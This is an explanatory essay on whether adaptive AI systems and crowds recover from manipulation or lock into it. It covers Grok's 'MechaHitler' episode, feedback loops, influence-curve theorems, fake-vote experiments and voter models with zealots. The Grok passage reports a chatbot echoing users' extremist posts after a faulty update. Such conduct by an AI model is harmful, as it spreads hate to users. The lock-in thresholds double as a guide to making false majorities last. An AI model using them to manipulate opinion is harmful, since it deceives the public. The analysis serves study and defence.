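# Do adaptive AI systems recover from manipulation or lock into it?

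## What counts as recovery, and what counts as lock-in?

Many AI systems keep learning after release. A recommender, the software that picks the next video or post, retrains on what people clicked. Some chatbots adjust to user ratings. Some agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, keep notes from one session to the next. Whoever supplies the clicks, ratings or notes can change how the system behaves, and some people do so on purpose. Once they stop and everyone else carries on as usual, the system may return to the behavior that honest use would have produced, or it may keep behaving as the manipulators made it behave.

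Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, went through a small version of this. On July 8, 2025 it began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that ran for 16 hours and left Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). One of the faulty instructions was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to an explanation from Grok's account, which the programmer Willison (2025) reprinted on his blog, this made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. xAI removed the code, but the episode still affected a newer model, Grok 4. When people asked for its surname, which it doesn't have, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI then instructed Grok 4 not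 to trust outside sources about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault, so Grok had taken in the hostile posts as context and not as training. (Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot, was meant to learn from its conversations, and Fortune (2016) reported that pranksters had it tweeting abuse within a day.) Even so, the Grok episode has most of the features that matter here: bad input, a change in behaviour, a fix, and a remnant that outlived the fix.

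### The terms

An *adaptive system* is one whose learned state keeps changing through interaction after deployment. That state might be a model's weights, a stored memory or a user profile. *Corruption* is input or feedback that someone has manipulated, temporarily or permanently. *Corrupted drift* is the change in the learned state that corruption causes, measured against the state that honest input would have produced over the same period. The state just before the attack is the wrong baseline because honest input would also have changed the system.

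It would have moved because of the feedback loop. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for studying society with the tools of physics, describes this loop in recommenders. Past engagement decides what people see, which changes what they do, and their behavior becomes the next round of training data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this with data from online shopping and music streaming, retraining the recommender at intervals. As more people followed its suggestions, individuals' consumption could become more varied, while demand across the whole population often became concentrated on the most popular items. This happened without a manipulator, so anyone comparing a system before and after an attack could easily attribute such a shift to the attacker.

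A system *recovers* if it returns to the honest state once the corruption stops and ordinary interaction continues. It is *locked in* if its own dynamics keep it in the corrupted state after the corruption stops. A chatbot that keeps a flaw only because nobody updates it is not locked in, since one round of decent training data might remove the flaw. Usage varies in the literature. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applies the word to the loop in which language models learn people's preferences while influencing them, which can entrench opinions without an attacker.

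### Where drift sits

Drift can occur in the model, in its users, or in the surrounding data, and one of these can recover while another does not. xAI could delete its own code but not a meme on the web, so it told Grok to stop looking the meme up.

People can also retain drift after its source is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) showed this with a simulated medical task in which volunteers sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. Some volunteers had advice from a simulated AI, which was right except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong. After 60 images the advice stopped, and everyone sorted 25 more alone. The assisted group misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples with the advice and 18% after it stopped, compared with 6% and 5% in the same phases for the group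 that never had help. That unassisted group provides a direct baseline for judging recovery. In a further experiment with a longer unaided phase, the assisted group's error rate barely fell, from 37% with the advice to 33% without it. The errors persisted even though the volunteers had learned the correct rule at the start and could see the cells the whole time.

Follow lists are an example of drift in the surrounding data. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7% did, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). People keep following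 such accounts after the algorithm is turned off, and because a chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, the algorithm still affects part of what they read.

Archives are slower and harder to clean. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of large language models on Wikipedia articles at roughly 1% in certain categories. That is small, and presumably little of it is manipulation. But other AI systems look things up in Wikipedia, so a model that was never corrupted can still repeat whatever gets in there.

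This makes recovery hard to confirm. Engineers who test only the model may find it fully recovered while its users retain the error, and those users will produce the next batch of training data.

### Exposure to whom?

"Continued exposure" means further interaction after the drift, and whether it helps depends largely on who is interacting with the system. If the manipulator never leaves, recovery in the sense above is impossible, and the question becomes how far a persistent minority can hold the system from where everyone else would take it. If the manipulator leaves and ordinary users continue, any recovery has to come from the system's own dynamics.

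Corrective material is a separate case because somebody has to notice the drift and supply the correction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose substantially, and later corrections reversed the effect. To judge recovery, we would need to know what happens to people who get no correction and simply go back to their usual reading, which this result doesn't show.

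Warnings count as neither recovery nor lock-in, since they come before the harm. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people alerted to possible AI mistakes picked up less of the bias, though with AI help they still made more errors than people who worked alone. Warnings therefore reduce the drift people would need to recover from, but this leaves open whether the remaining drift goes away.

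### A worked example

Let e be the error: the distance between the system's state and the honest one, after the corruption has stopped. Two things act on it at each step. An *anchor*, meaning a source of information that the feedback loop does not change (independent evidence, say, or a fixed reference dataset), removes a fraction k of the error. The feedback loop adds a fraction g back, because the system's skewed outputs produce skewed data. So at each step

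e becomes (1 − k + g) × e.

Whether the system recovers or locks in depends on whether g is smaller or larger than k. The example below uses k = 0.1 and a starting error of 100.

| Loop gain g | Multiplier per step | Error after 5 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 59 | halves about every 7 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 77 | halves about every 14 steps |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 95 | halves about every 69 steps |
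| 0.10 | 1.00 | 100 | never changes |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 128 | grows, doubling about every 14 steps |

A modest feedback loop doubles the time to recover without preventing recovery. A slightly stronger one prevents it altogether.

Errors in real systems cannot grow forever. A recommender cannot fill more than 100% of a feed with one kind of post, and people who already believe something cannot be persuaded of it again. The simplest way to model this limit is to set the largest possible error to 1 and let the gain shrink from g to g × (1 − e) as the error e grows. With k = 0.1 and g = 0.15, the error then climbs only until the reduced gain equals k, at e = 1 − k/g, or one third, and stays there. This is a *degraded equilibrium*, a state that is stable under the system's dynamics but worse than another it could have reached.

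In this version, when g is above k, any error grows to one third, even one caused by random noise, so the honest state is unstable even without manipulation. The more interesting cases have two stable states, an honest one and a degraded one. Each has its own *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the system moves to that state. The system then recovers from a push unless it crosses the boundary between the basins. This requires the gain to vary with the state in the right way, for instance with how popular an option already is, a relationship that influence curves describe.

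Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, works out a case of this kind. His subject is human skill under AI assistance, with no manipulation involved, and the model is theory with illustrative numbers, but the geometry carries over. Skill is a stock z between 0 and 1. It grows with independent practice and decays without it, and it is harder to rebuild when little is left, because mentors and routines have gone too:

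rate of change of z = η s z^γ (1 − z) − ρ (1 − s) z, with γ greater than 1.

Here s is the amount of practice, η the speed of rebuilding and ρ the speed of decay. With Battu's values (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, and s = 0.85 without AI help), skill without AI settles at about 0.95 if it starts above a threshold of about 0.05. Heavy AI use reduces practice so much that this high stable level disappears and skill declines. If the AI is then switched off when skill has fallen to 0.10, skill returns to 0.95, but if it has already fallen to 0.04, it keeps falling to zero under the same conditions that used to sustain it.

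This is *hysteresis*, in which undoing the cause does not undo the effect, so recovery has to take a different path. Iron, for example, stays magnetised after the magnetic field is gone, and demagnetising it takes heat or a field in the opposite direction. In Battu's model, recovery requires either rebuilding skill directly until it passes the threshold, or changing the conditions for long enough that the threshold drops below the remaining skill.

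### Slow recovery looks like lock-in

In the table's rows for 0.09 and 0.10, one system has an error of 95 after five steps and the other has an error of 100. The first will recover completely and the second never will, but with any noise in the measurements, nobody could tell them apart at that point.

Ecologists often struggle to tell slow recovery from lock-in. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, several years of added nitrogen let European grasses displace a diverse native grassland. After the nitrogen stopped, the soil returned to its original low level, but the European grasses stayed for decades. Francis, Abbott and colleagues give two possible explanations in *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*. Both grasslands may be stable in poor soil, in which case the natives will not return without help. Or only the native grassland may be stable, in which case the European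 grasses will eventually give way, but very slowly. The observations fit either explanation. Doing nothing is an option only under the second, and even then the wait may be too long to accept. Francis and colleagues cite a review of eight lakes in Europe and the United States where cutting phosphorus pollution worked every time, but took between 5 and 30 years.

A short study can even be wrong about which of two settings depends more on history. *Community assembly* (Fukami and Nakajima, 2011) simulated plants colonising identical patches of ground in different orders and measured how much the order of arrival mattered. In one comparison, arrival order mattered more in one setting for roughly the first 70 years but ended up mattering less there than in the other.

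The tissue-sample experiments have the same problem on a scale of minutes. Vicente and Matute give two possible explanations for the leftover errors: people were slow to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they had learned its mistake. The first effect would probably wear off with practice, but the second might not. The unaided phases contained only five or ten of the critical samples, too few to tell which explanation is right. A longer follow-up would help, and so would varying the size of the initial push. If there is a threshold, the effects of small pushes will fade and those of large ones will persist, whereas if recovery is just slow, both will fade in the same way.

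### Back to what?

A stable state is not necessarily a good one. Battu notes that a deep basin in his model may be a routine that suited old conditions but no longer suits the new ones. The state before an attack may also have faults, and restoring an earlier version of a system restores them. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) noted that Grok had already engaged in Holocaust denial that May, before the July episode.

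Often there is no clean earlier state to return to. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, 76% of the participants were already using X's algorithmic feed, so for most of them the baseline reflected months or years of the algorithm's choices. It is better to compare a system with how it would behave on honest input, but honest input doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, demand often concentrated on the items that were already popular even though nobody manipulated the system. A system can therefore recover fully from manipulation and still concentrate demand in this way.

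## When does false popularity correct itself?

Suppose someone buys a few hundred fake votes for the weaker of two options and then stops. Real people keep arriving, and some of them lean toward whichever option is ahead when they vote. The fake lead therefore attracts real votes, which make it look more genuine to the next person. In the simplest case, an exact test based on a single curve shows whether such a lead can last.

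### The influence curve

People choose between A and B one at a time. Each person sees x, A's share of the choices so far, and chooses A with probability f(x), where f is called the *influence curve*. Because f averages over everyone who might arrive next, it can describe a crowd in which some people copy the majority and others ignore it. By convention, A is the less appealing option, so no more than half of people choose it when the two have equal shares.

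After n choices, A has received nx of them. The next person adds f(x) to that count on average, so the expected change in A's share is

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1).

The share therefore falls when f(x) is below x and rises when f(x) is above x. If A has 80% of past choices but only 60% of newcomers choose it, A's share falls, even though most newcomers still follow the majority.

The share stops moving where the curve f(x) meets the diagonal y = x. Whether it stays there depends on the direction of the crossing. If the curve crosses the diagonal from above, f(x) is greater than x just to the left, which pushes the share up, and less than x just to the right, which pushes it down. Small disturbances therefore die out, and the equilibrium is stable. If the curve crosses from below, the share moves away from the crossing on either side, so the crossing marks the boundary between two basins of attraction.

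*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but A starts with an accidental share of 95%. Newcomers compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, so 55% of them choose A. Once there are as many newcomers as there were original choices, A's share has fallen to 75%, and the next group sees a weaker signal in A's favor. The table continues the example, with each new group as large as all the earlier ones combined.

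| Total choices, relative to the start | A's share so far | Share of the next group choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 38% |
| 8 | 49% | 32% |
| 16 | 40% | 28% |

A loses its majority by the time the number of choices has grown eightfold, and its share keeps falling toward 15%, where this curve crosses the diagonal.

Building on earlier work by the mathematicians Hill, Lane and Sudderth, *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result that the inferior option, A, can lock in if and only if the curve enters the region y > x > 0.5. This happens when, at some majority for A, newcomers choose A even more often than their predecessors did.

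Suppose the curve is above the diagonal at some share greater than one half. The theorem assumes that a few people dissent even from a unanimous crowd, so the curve is below the diagonal at x = 1. It must therefore cross the diagonal from above somewhere in between, and that crossing is a stable equilibrium with A in the lead. If the curve instead stays below the diagonal from 0.5 to 1, every majority for A shrinks until it is gone.

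If the curve never enters the region, fake votes can delay the correction but can't create a permanent majority, however many there are. If it does enter, a manipulator only has to push the share past the boundary between the basins, and the majority will then last without more fake votes.

Self-correction in the theorem's sense is weaker than recovery, though. It means only that A does not keep a majority, so A could still settle at 45% when honest input would have left it at 20%. This cannot happen if the curve crosses the diagonal just once, because every starting point then leads to the same share.

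How strong does the influence have to be? Gelastopoulos and colleagues work through the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped model of choice:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 + d)/(1 − d)) × e^(b(1 − 2x))).

Here d is the quality gap, the difference between B's and A's chances of being chosen when they are equally popular, and b sets the slope. With d = 0.2, a 60–40 preference for B, lock-in is possible only if b exceeds about 3. At that value, each extra percentage point of popularity raises A's share of newcomers by 1.5 percentage points at the steepest part of the curve. With b = 4, the stable shares for A are about 1% and 96%, and the boundary between them is at about 60%. Fake votes that lift A to 55% therefore have no lasting effect, while fake votes that lift it to 65% will probably lead to a share of about 96%.

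### Crowds that corrected themselves

Most experiments have found influence well below that level. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. The participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time. Van de Rijt treats this result, one of the best-known demonstrations of conformity, as a point on an influence curve, and 37% is far below the 100% who had chosen the wrong answer before. When one person in the group gave the right answer, the error rate fell to 9%.

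He did the same with several later experiments in which researchers had made an option look popular even though it was no better than its rival, and sometimes worse.

| Task | Popularity shown | Share of newcomers following |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lines, unanimous actors | 100% | 37% |
| Matching lines, one dissenter | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| The same, with a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
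| Signing petitions | 99% | 52% |
| Funding projects online | 80% | 66% |
| Rating a wine tainted with vinegar above an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

The urn game is the hardest test. Each player privately saw one ball and then heard all the earlier guesses. In theory, after a run of identical guesses, a rational player should ignore their own ball and copy the earlier guesses, so a wrong run should continue forever. Real players gave their own ball too much weight for wrong runs to last forever. But 77% against 90% is not far below the diagonal, so errors in the urn game would fade much more slowly than in Asch's experiment.

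#### The song market

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports the largest and most disputed of these experiments. In an online music market, 12,207 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands, each shown with its number of downloads so far. After a start-up period, the researchers reversed the chart in two separate copies of the market. The most popular song got the download count and position of the least popular, the second got those of the 47th, and so on. From then on, real downloads added to the false counts.

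Salganik and Watts concluded that false popularity had become real for most songs, although the very best recovered in the long run. Van de Rijt drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the same data. He treated the 48 songs as 24 swapped pairs and kept the 20 in which the swap had promoted the worse song. The worse song's advantage shrank in all 20 pairs, and in most of them people downloaded the better song more often after the swap.

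These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Salganik and Watts found that the false chart changed what people downloaded, and van de Rijt found that the change was wearing off. Neither could see where the market would have settled, because the experiment ended while the songs were still changing places. Among the later participants, the most popular song beat the least popular one by 99 downloads to 58 in one market but only by 75 to 74 in the other. The direction of the second result favors van de Rijt, but the two songs were still nearly tied, which is far from recovery.

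Using pairs is also a problem because the theorem covers only two options, and people were choosing among 48 songs. In an earlier version of *The marginal majority effect* (2024), Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues note that no general theory yet handles many options when influence changes partly smoothly and partly in jumps with rank.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, suggest why songs could recover. They split each participant's behavior in the song market into two steps, choosing what to listen to and choosing what to download. Popularity mattered only at the first step. Once people had played a song, they seem to have judged it for themselves. Each listen therefore slightly counteracted the false chart, but only for songs that somebody played.

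#### A longer run

Van de Rijt then ran an experiment large enough to observe a complete correction. He recruited 5,068 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them seven two-way choices, such as which of two artworks they preferred or which film star should be president. In a control group that saw no popularity counts, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option, A. Another group saw a running count that started with 100 to 138 invented votes for A and 7 to 9 for B, a false lead of roughly 93% to 7%.

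The first hundred people to see the false counts chose A about half the time. The next hundred chose it somewhat less often, and everyone after that consistently preferred B. By the end, B had overtaken A on all seven questions.

The experiment also included the comparison that recovery requires, a group of about 530 people who saw true counts starting from zero. For five of the seven questions, the share of people choosing A differed by less than four percentage points between the honest and manipulated runs. For a question about environmental proposals it was 35.5% in the manipulated run and 23.5% in the honest one. B won either way, but the false start may have cost it much of its margin. (There was only one honest run per question, so the luck of the early votes could explain some of that gap.)

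### Why some crowds do not

Other experiments have produced lasting majorities for the less appealing option, even though influence was far less steep than the logistic curve requires. Gelastopoulos and colleagues trace this to a jump in the curve at 50%. Some people care mainly about which option is ahead and little about how far, so they all switch at once when A goes from 49% to 51%. The size M of this jump is the *marginal majority effect*.

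Their main result is that A can lock in whenever M is greater than d. Suppose 35% of people choose A whenever it is behind and 55% choose it whenever it is ahead. The jump M is 0.2. At the midpoint between the two rates, 45% choose A and 55% don't, so the quality gap d is 0.1. Once A is ahead, it keeps attracting 55% of newcomers, so its share settles at 55% and it stays ahead. If A is less appealing, so that the rates are 25% and 45%, M is still 0.2 but d is 0.3. A then attracts only 45% of newcomers even when it leads, so it loses the lead.

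This kind of lock-in can be completely stable with a majority of only 55%. It is also easy to produce, because the boundary between the basins is at 50%. A manipulator only needs to put A slightly ahead and keep it there until enough votes have accumulated that chance is unlikely to reverse the lead.

It can also happen with no manipulator. Gelastopoulos and colleagues derive a minimum probability of lock-in from an honest start:

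P(lock-in) ≥ 2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

For M = 0.2 and d = 0.1, this comes to about 13%. Honest input in such a system usually produces B but sometimes produces A, which complicates the idea of "the state honest input would have produced". A manipulator therefore changes the odds of each outcome.

To test the condition, they reanalyzed three sets of experiments, with 57 questions in total. The first was van de Rijt's seven choices, where the jumps were too modest to overcome the large quality gaps. In the second, Macy and colleagues (2019) asked Americans whether they agreed with 20 political statements, telling them only whether Republicans or Democrats had supported each statement more so far. For 19 of the 20 statements, the party that was naturally less supportive ended up as the main supporter at least once. In the third, Frey and van de Rijt (2021) had many separate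 groups of 15 or 100 people answer each of 30 quiz questions on visual puzzles, art and geometry.

Across all three, A, the less appealing option, finished ahead in at least one group for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, but for only 5 of the 26 where M did not. Two other questions had too little data. That is a striking fit for such a simple rule, but finishing ahead in one group is a loose definition of lock-in. In a group of 100 choosing between two nearly equal options, A will sometimes finish ahead by luck, and M is also most likely to exceed d when the options are nearly equal. The main analysis also used the same answers to estimate the curves and to check the outcomes, although a further analysis that separated the two gave largely similar results. Van de Rijt's experiment is a tougher test because A started far ahead and had thousands of choices in which to lose its lead.

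Whether false popularity corrects itself probably depends a great deal on what people are shown. People in the party experiment never learned how large a majority was, so a shrinking lead looked the same as a growing one. In van de Rijt's experiment, people saw the actual counts, so the signal weakened as A lost ground. The type of question seems to matter too. Gelastopoulos and colleagues report in their 2024 version that the jump was largest for geometry, where many people presumably had no idea of the answer, and smaller for visual puzzles and matters of taste. These results suggest that false popularity is most likely to last when people know little about the question and see only which option is ahead.

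### One fake vote, up or down

Fake up-votes and fake down-votes on a real website can have different effects. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarizes an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) on a site that worked much like Reddit. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 new comments to receive one fake up-vote, one fake down-vote or no fake vote.

Comments with a fake up-vote were more likely to receive further up-votes. Comments with a fake down-vote attracted more down-votes than untouched comments, but they attracted even more up-votes. Their final ratings were slightly higher than those of untouched comments, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to fake votes of either kind bringing in more voters, and to voters' general preference for giving positive ratings.

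This crowd corrected unfair criticism but amplified unfair praise. The two-option theorem does not apply directly, because a comment does not compete against a single alternative and readers can choose not to vote. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that recovers from one kind of attack will also recover from the opposite kind.

### How long correction takes

The expected change in the share is divided by n + 1, so each new choice moves the share less as the count grows. Suppose that 40% of newcomers choose A regardless of the tally. If A starts with 110 fake votes and B with 10, A loses its majority after about 500 real choices. If A starts with 1,100 and B with 100, the starting share is the same, but the correction takes about 5,000 real choices. A's share eventually approaches 40% however many fake votes there are at the start, but a manipulator can prolong the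 correction indefinitely by adding more.

Deleting the fake votes helps, but the real votes that people cast because of them remain. In a self-correcting system, deletion only speeds up recovery. In a system with two stable shares, it could determine which one A settles at, if it brings A's share back below the boundary between them.

Influence slows things further. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews the mathematics of these processes and gives the rate. Close to a stable equilibrium where the curve has slope s, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to

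(n₀ / n)^(1 − s),

where n₀ is the number of choices when the correction starts and n is the number so far. With no influence (s = 0), cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many choices. At s = 0.5 it takes a hundred times as many.

In one of the models Franchini reviews, two products are equally good. Each new customer asks three earlier customers what they bought, buys the majority's choice with probability p, and otherwise buys the other product. If p is above 5/6, a lead for either product can last. At p = 7/8, the leader settles at about 79% of the market. If p is below 5/6, every lead eventually disappears, but this can be extremely slow. At p = 0.8, the slope at the 50% mark is 0.9, so the number of customers would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut a small lead to a tenth of its size. Under the theorem, this market counts as self-correcting, even though the correction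 would take too long for anyone to observe.

### Quality is whatever people choose

Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one that at least half of people choose when the two are equally popular, or when they know nothing about popularity. An option with higher "quality" in these results therefore need not be better made, more useful or true.

Measuring quality by what most people choose on their own is hard to object to for songs and wallpaper, but the definition matters more for facts. For the quiz questions, which had definite right answers, Gelastopoulos and colleagues labeled as A whichever answer fewer people chose on their own, whether or not it was right. If most people working alone get a geometry problem wrong, the wrong answer counts as the higher-quality option. A crowd that corrects itself will return to that wrong answer, even if somebody has used fake votes to promote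 the right one. Some of the lock-ins in that experiment may also have been on the right answer.

The theory also assumes that manipulation changes only the tally, not the curve. This holds for fake votes but not for persuasion, which changes what people would choose even without seeing a tally. Vicente and Matute's volunteers, for example, kept repeating the AI's mistakes after its advice had stopped. If the same thing happens to voters, the curve will cross the diagonal at a different point, and the crowd will return to that point instead of the right one.

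### When people cannot see the alternative

In all the two-way experiments described so far, people could choose the unpopular option as easily as the popular one. Van de Rijt also tested a version in which the unpopular option was harder to choose, because each participant could pick only from the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. The invented voters counted as predecessors. If both predecessors had chosen A, the software recorded another choice of A without asking anyone.

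The effect is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that a person picks A when both options are visible. Two random predecessors both chose A with probability x², and they chose differently with probability 2x(1 − x). So

f(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)q,

and therefore

f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2q − 1).

The outcome now depends on whether q, the share of people who choose A when they see both options, is above or below one half. In the experiment, q was above one half for two of the seven questions, and A locked in on both. It was 53.6% on the election question and 55.1% on the environmental one. With the same false head start but both options always shown, 42.6% and 35.5% of people chose A on these questions, and B won both.

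For the other five questions, q was between about 35% and 43%, so A should eventually lose, but the formula implies that this would take extremely long. For example, if q is 40% and A starts with a 93% share, A would lose its majority once there were about five times as many choices as at the start, provided both options were always visible. It would take about 400,000 times as many if exposure were tied to popularity. A ranking that makes unpopular items hard to find pushes a system some way toward this second case.

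The lock-in theorem also assumes that a few people will dissent even from a unanimous crowd. Hiding the alternative removes that dissent, so f(1) = 1. Once everyone has chosen A, nobody sees B, and even a population that would prefer B by a wide margin cannot return to it.

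## In voter models, what remains after the manipulators leave?

A fake lead shrinks if the influence curve is below the diagonal and grows if the curve is above it. In the *voter model*, which mathematicians introduced in the 1970s, the curve runs along the diagonal, so if an opinion has 70% support, 70% of the people who are choosing adopt it. The model has a fixed number of participants, each with opinion A or opinion B. Now and then, a random participant copies the opinion of another random participant.

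### Copying alone does not undo drift

Let x be the share of participants with opinion A. The share rises when someone with opinion B copies someone with opinion A, which has probability (1 − x)x at each step. It falls when the opposite happens, which has probability x(1 − x). These probabilities are equal for every x, so the expected share doesn't change. If a campaign moves x from 50% to 70% and then stops, the expected share stays at 70% rather than returning to 50%. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) notes that in a very large population, every share from 0 to 100% is a fixed point.

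In a finite population, the actual share changes at random until everyone agrees, after which nobody is left with the other opinion to copy. Since the expected share is still 70% and the share can only end at 0% or 100%, the population becomes unanimous for A with probability 0.7. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2014) lists this result among the model's basic properties. The probability would have been 0.5 without the campaign.

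Each person copied their opinion from somebody, who copied it from somebody else. After enough copying, everyone's opinion traces back to the same person on the day the campaign ended. That person is equally likely to be anyone, and 70% of people held opinion A that day, so there is a 70% chance that everyone ends up with opinion A.

The share has a 60% chance of passing through 50% again before the voters reach unanimity, but nothing keeps it there. The dynamics do not hold it at 70% either, so it is locked in only once the voters are unanimous.

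A voter model can take a very long time to reach unanimity. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), gives the average time as proportional to population size when the population is fully mixed. If the manipulators leave 70% of people holding their opinion, the average works out at about 0.6 rounds per person, where a round is long enough for each person to update once on average. A thousand people would need about 600 rounds and a million people about 600,000. After 1,000 rounds, the share in the larger population would usually still be within four percentage points of 70%, so the manipulators' effect would remain almost unchanged.

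Who the manipulators convert also matters if people can copy only their own contacts. Starnini and colleagues explain that on such a network, the plain share of people holding an opinion is no longer conserved, but the share weighted by each person's number of contacts is. Converting one person with 1,000 contacts therefore has the same expected long-run effect as converting 100 people with ten contacts each.

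### Manipulators who stay, and anchors who stay

A *zealot* is a participant who influences others but never changes opinion. A manipulator who keeps posting is a zealot, and so is an honest person who has checked the facts and won't budge. If Z+ zealots support A and Z− support B, the long-run average share of A is

Z+ / (Z+ + Z−).

The formula follows from tracing each opinion back to its source. Every chain of copying now ends at a zealot, because zealots copy nobody, and each zealot is equally likely to be that source. So with 10 manipulators and 30 honest anchors, an average of 25% of the population will hold the manipulators' opinion, regardless of how many held it at the start.

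Mobilia and colleagues also derive that the gap between the current share and the long-run average shrinks at a rate equal to the zealots' fraction of the population. The table applies this to a population of 1,000.

| Zealots | Long-run average share of A | Gap halves about every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for A, 30 for B | 25% | 17 rounds |
| 30 for B, after the 10 for A have left | 0% | 23 rounds |
| 1 for A, 1 for B | 50% | 350 rounds |
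| 1 for A | 100% | 690 rounds |
| None | Wherever it was | Never |

A lone manipulator who stays therefore eventually brings everyone to its opinion. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) describes the same result, in which a population with one stubborn participant converges to that participant's opinion from any starting point. If the manipulators leave while honest anchors stay, the anchors bring everyone back, but without anchors the drift remains.

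With 10 zealots against 30, the share typically strays about 7 percentage points to either side of its 25% average. With one on each side, every share is equally likely in the long run, so the 50% average is a poor guide to the share on any particular day. Mobilia and colleagues show that this spread depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on the number of other people, and they conclude that a few zealots can prevent consensus in a large population. However, how quickly the share approaches its long-run average depends on the zealots' fraction of the population. The same 40 zealots in a population of a million would still hold the average at 25%, but the gap would take about 17,000 rounds to halve.

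Distance can also weaken a lone zealot's influence. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* placed participants on an infinite grid where they could copy only their neighbors. On a line or a flat grid, the zealot eventually won everyone over, though extremely slowly on the flat grid. On a three-dimensional grid, the zealot's influence faded with distance, because a chain of copying there may never reach the zealot. In one example that started from an even split, a participant about three steps from the zealot ended up with the zealot's opinion less than 52% of the time.

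### Checking an outside source

Suppose that people mostly copy one another but occasionally look something up. At rate a, each participant consults an outside source and adopts what it gives them, which is A with probability q. Copying still has no effect on the expected share, so only the source moves it:

dx/dt = a(q − x).

This is a restoring force, and the source is an anchor. Caligiuri and Galla (2023), in *Noisy voter models in switching environments*, derive an equation of this form for people under outside influence and confirm that copying does not appear in it. The source can also be a group of people. Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2018), in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*, prove that a population with zealots behaves like a zealot-free population whose members sometimes change their opinions independently, with a bias toward the opinion held by more zealots.

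The gap between x and q halves every 0.69/a units of time. If people consult the source once every 20 days on average, a is 0.05 per day and the half-life is about 14 days. If q is 50% and a campaign raises the share to 70%, the share falls to about 60% two weeks after the campaign ends and 55% after four. Neither the size of the population nor the amount of copying changes the half-life.

However, the share can drift faster than it recovers. Suppose that during the campaign people also adopt the manipulators' opinion once every 20 days. The two influences add up, so the share moves toward 75% with a half-life of 7 days. Once the manipulators stop, only the honest source influences people, so the share recovers with a half-life of 14 days.

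The equation describes an average, which can mislead in small groups. When q is 50% and a group of N people makes fewer than about two consultations per N acts of copying, the group spends most of its time near unanimity and occasionally switches sides. Starnini and colleagues simulated this with 500 participants. When spontaneous changes of opinion were rare, nearly everyone agreed most of the time. When they were 40 times as common, the group stayed close to an even split. Across many small groups that rarely check anything, the average can return to 50% while half of the groups are almost entirely on the manipulators' side.

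The population recovers to q, which need not be the truth. If a manipulator gets into the source and raises q from 50% to 70%, the population will move to 70% and stay there, even without fake accounts. Discussion among the participants doesn't reliably fix this. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which models imitation with committed leaders, warns that when a few well-connected people have most of the influence, communication can amplify false information as much as true.

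### Influence that comes and goes

Real campaigns often stop and start. Caligiuri and Galla modeled a group of influencers, which could stand for media or advertising, who all back A for a while, then all back B, and so on. Everyone else copies one another and sometimes changes opinion at random. What happens depends on whether the influencers switch faster or slower than

2a + α/(1 + α),

where a is now the rate of random changes, α is the influencers' weight relative to the rest of the population, and copying has a rate of 1. The same expression gives the speed at which the population approaches its equilibrium between switches.

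In one set of simulations, with 200 participants, a = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the threshold was a switching rate of about 0.35. When the influencers switched at a rate of 0.2, the population had time to follow them, and A's share was usually close to one extreme or the other. At a rate of 0.7, the influencers reversed before they had moved people far, and the share stayed mostly in the middle. Under slow switching, the population leaves the corrupted state each time, but only because the opposing campaign pushes it to the other extreme.

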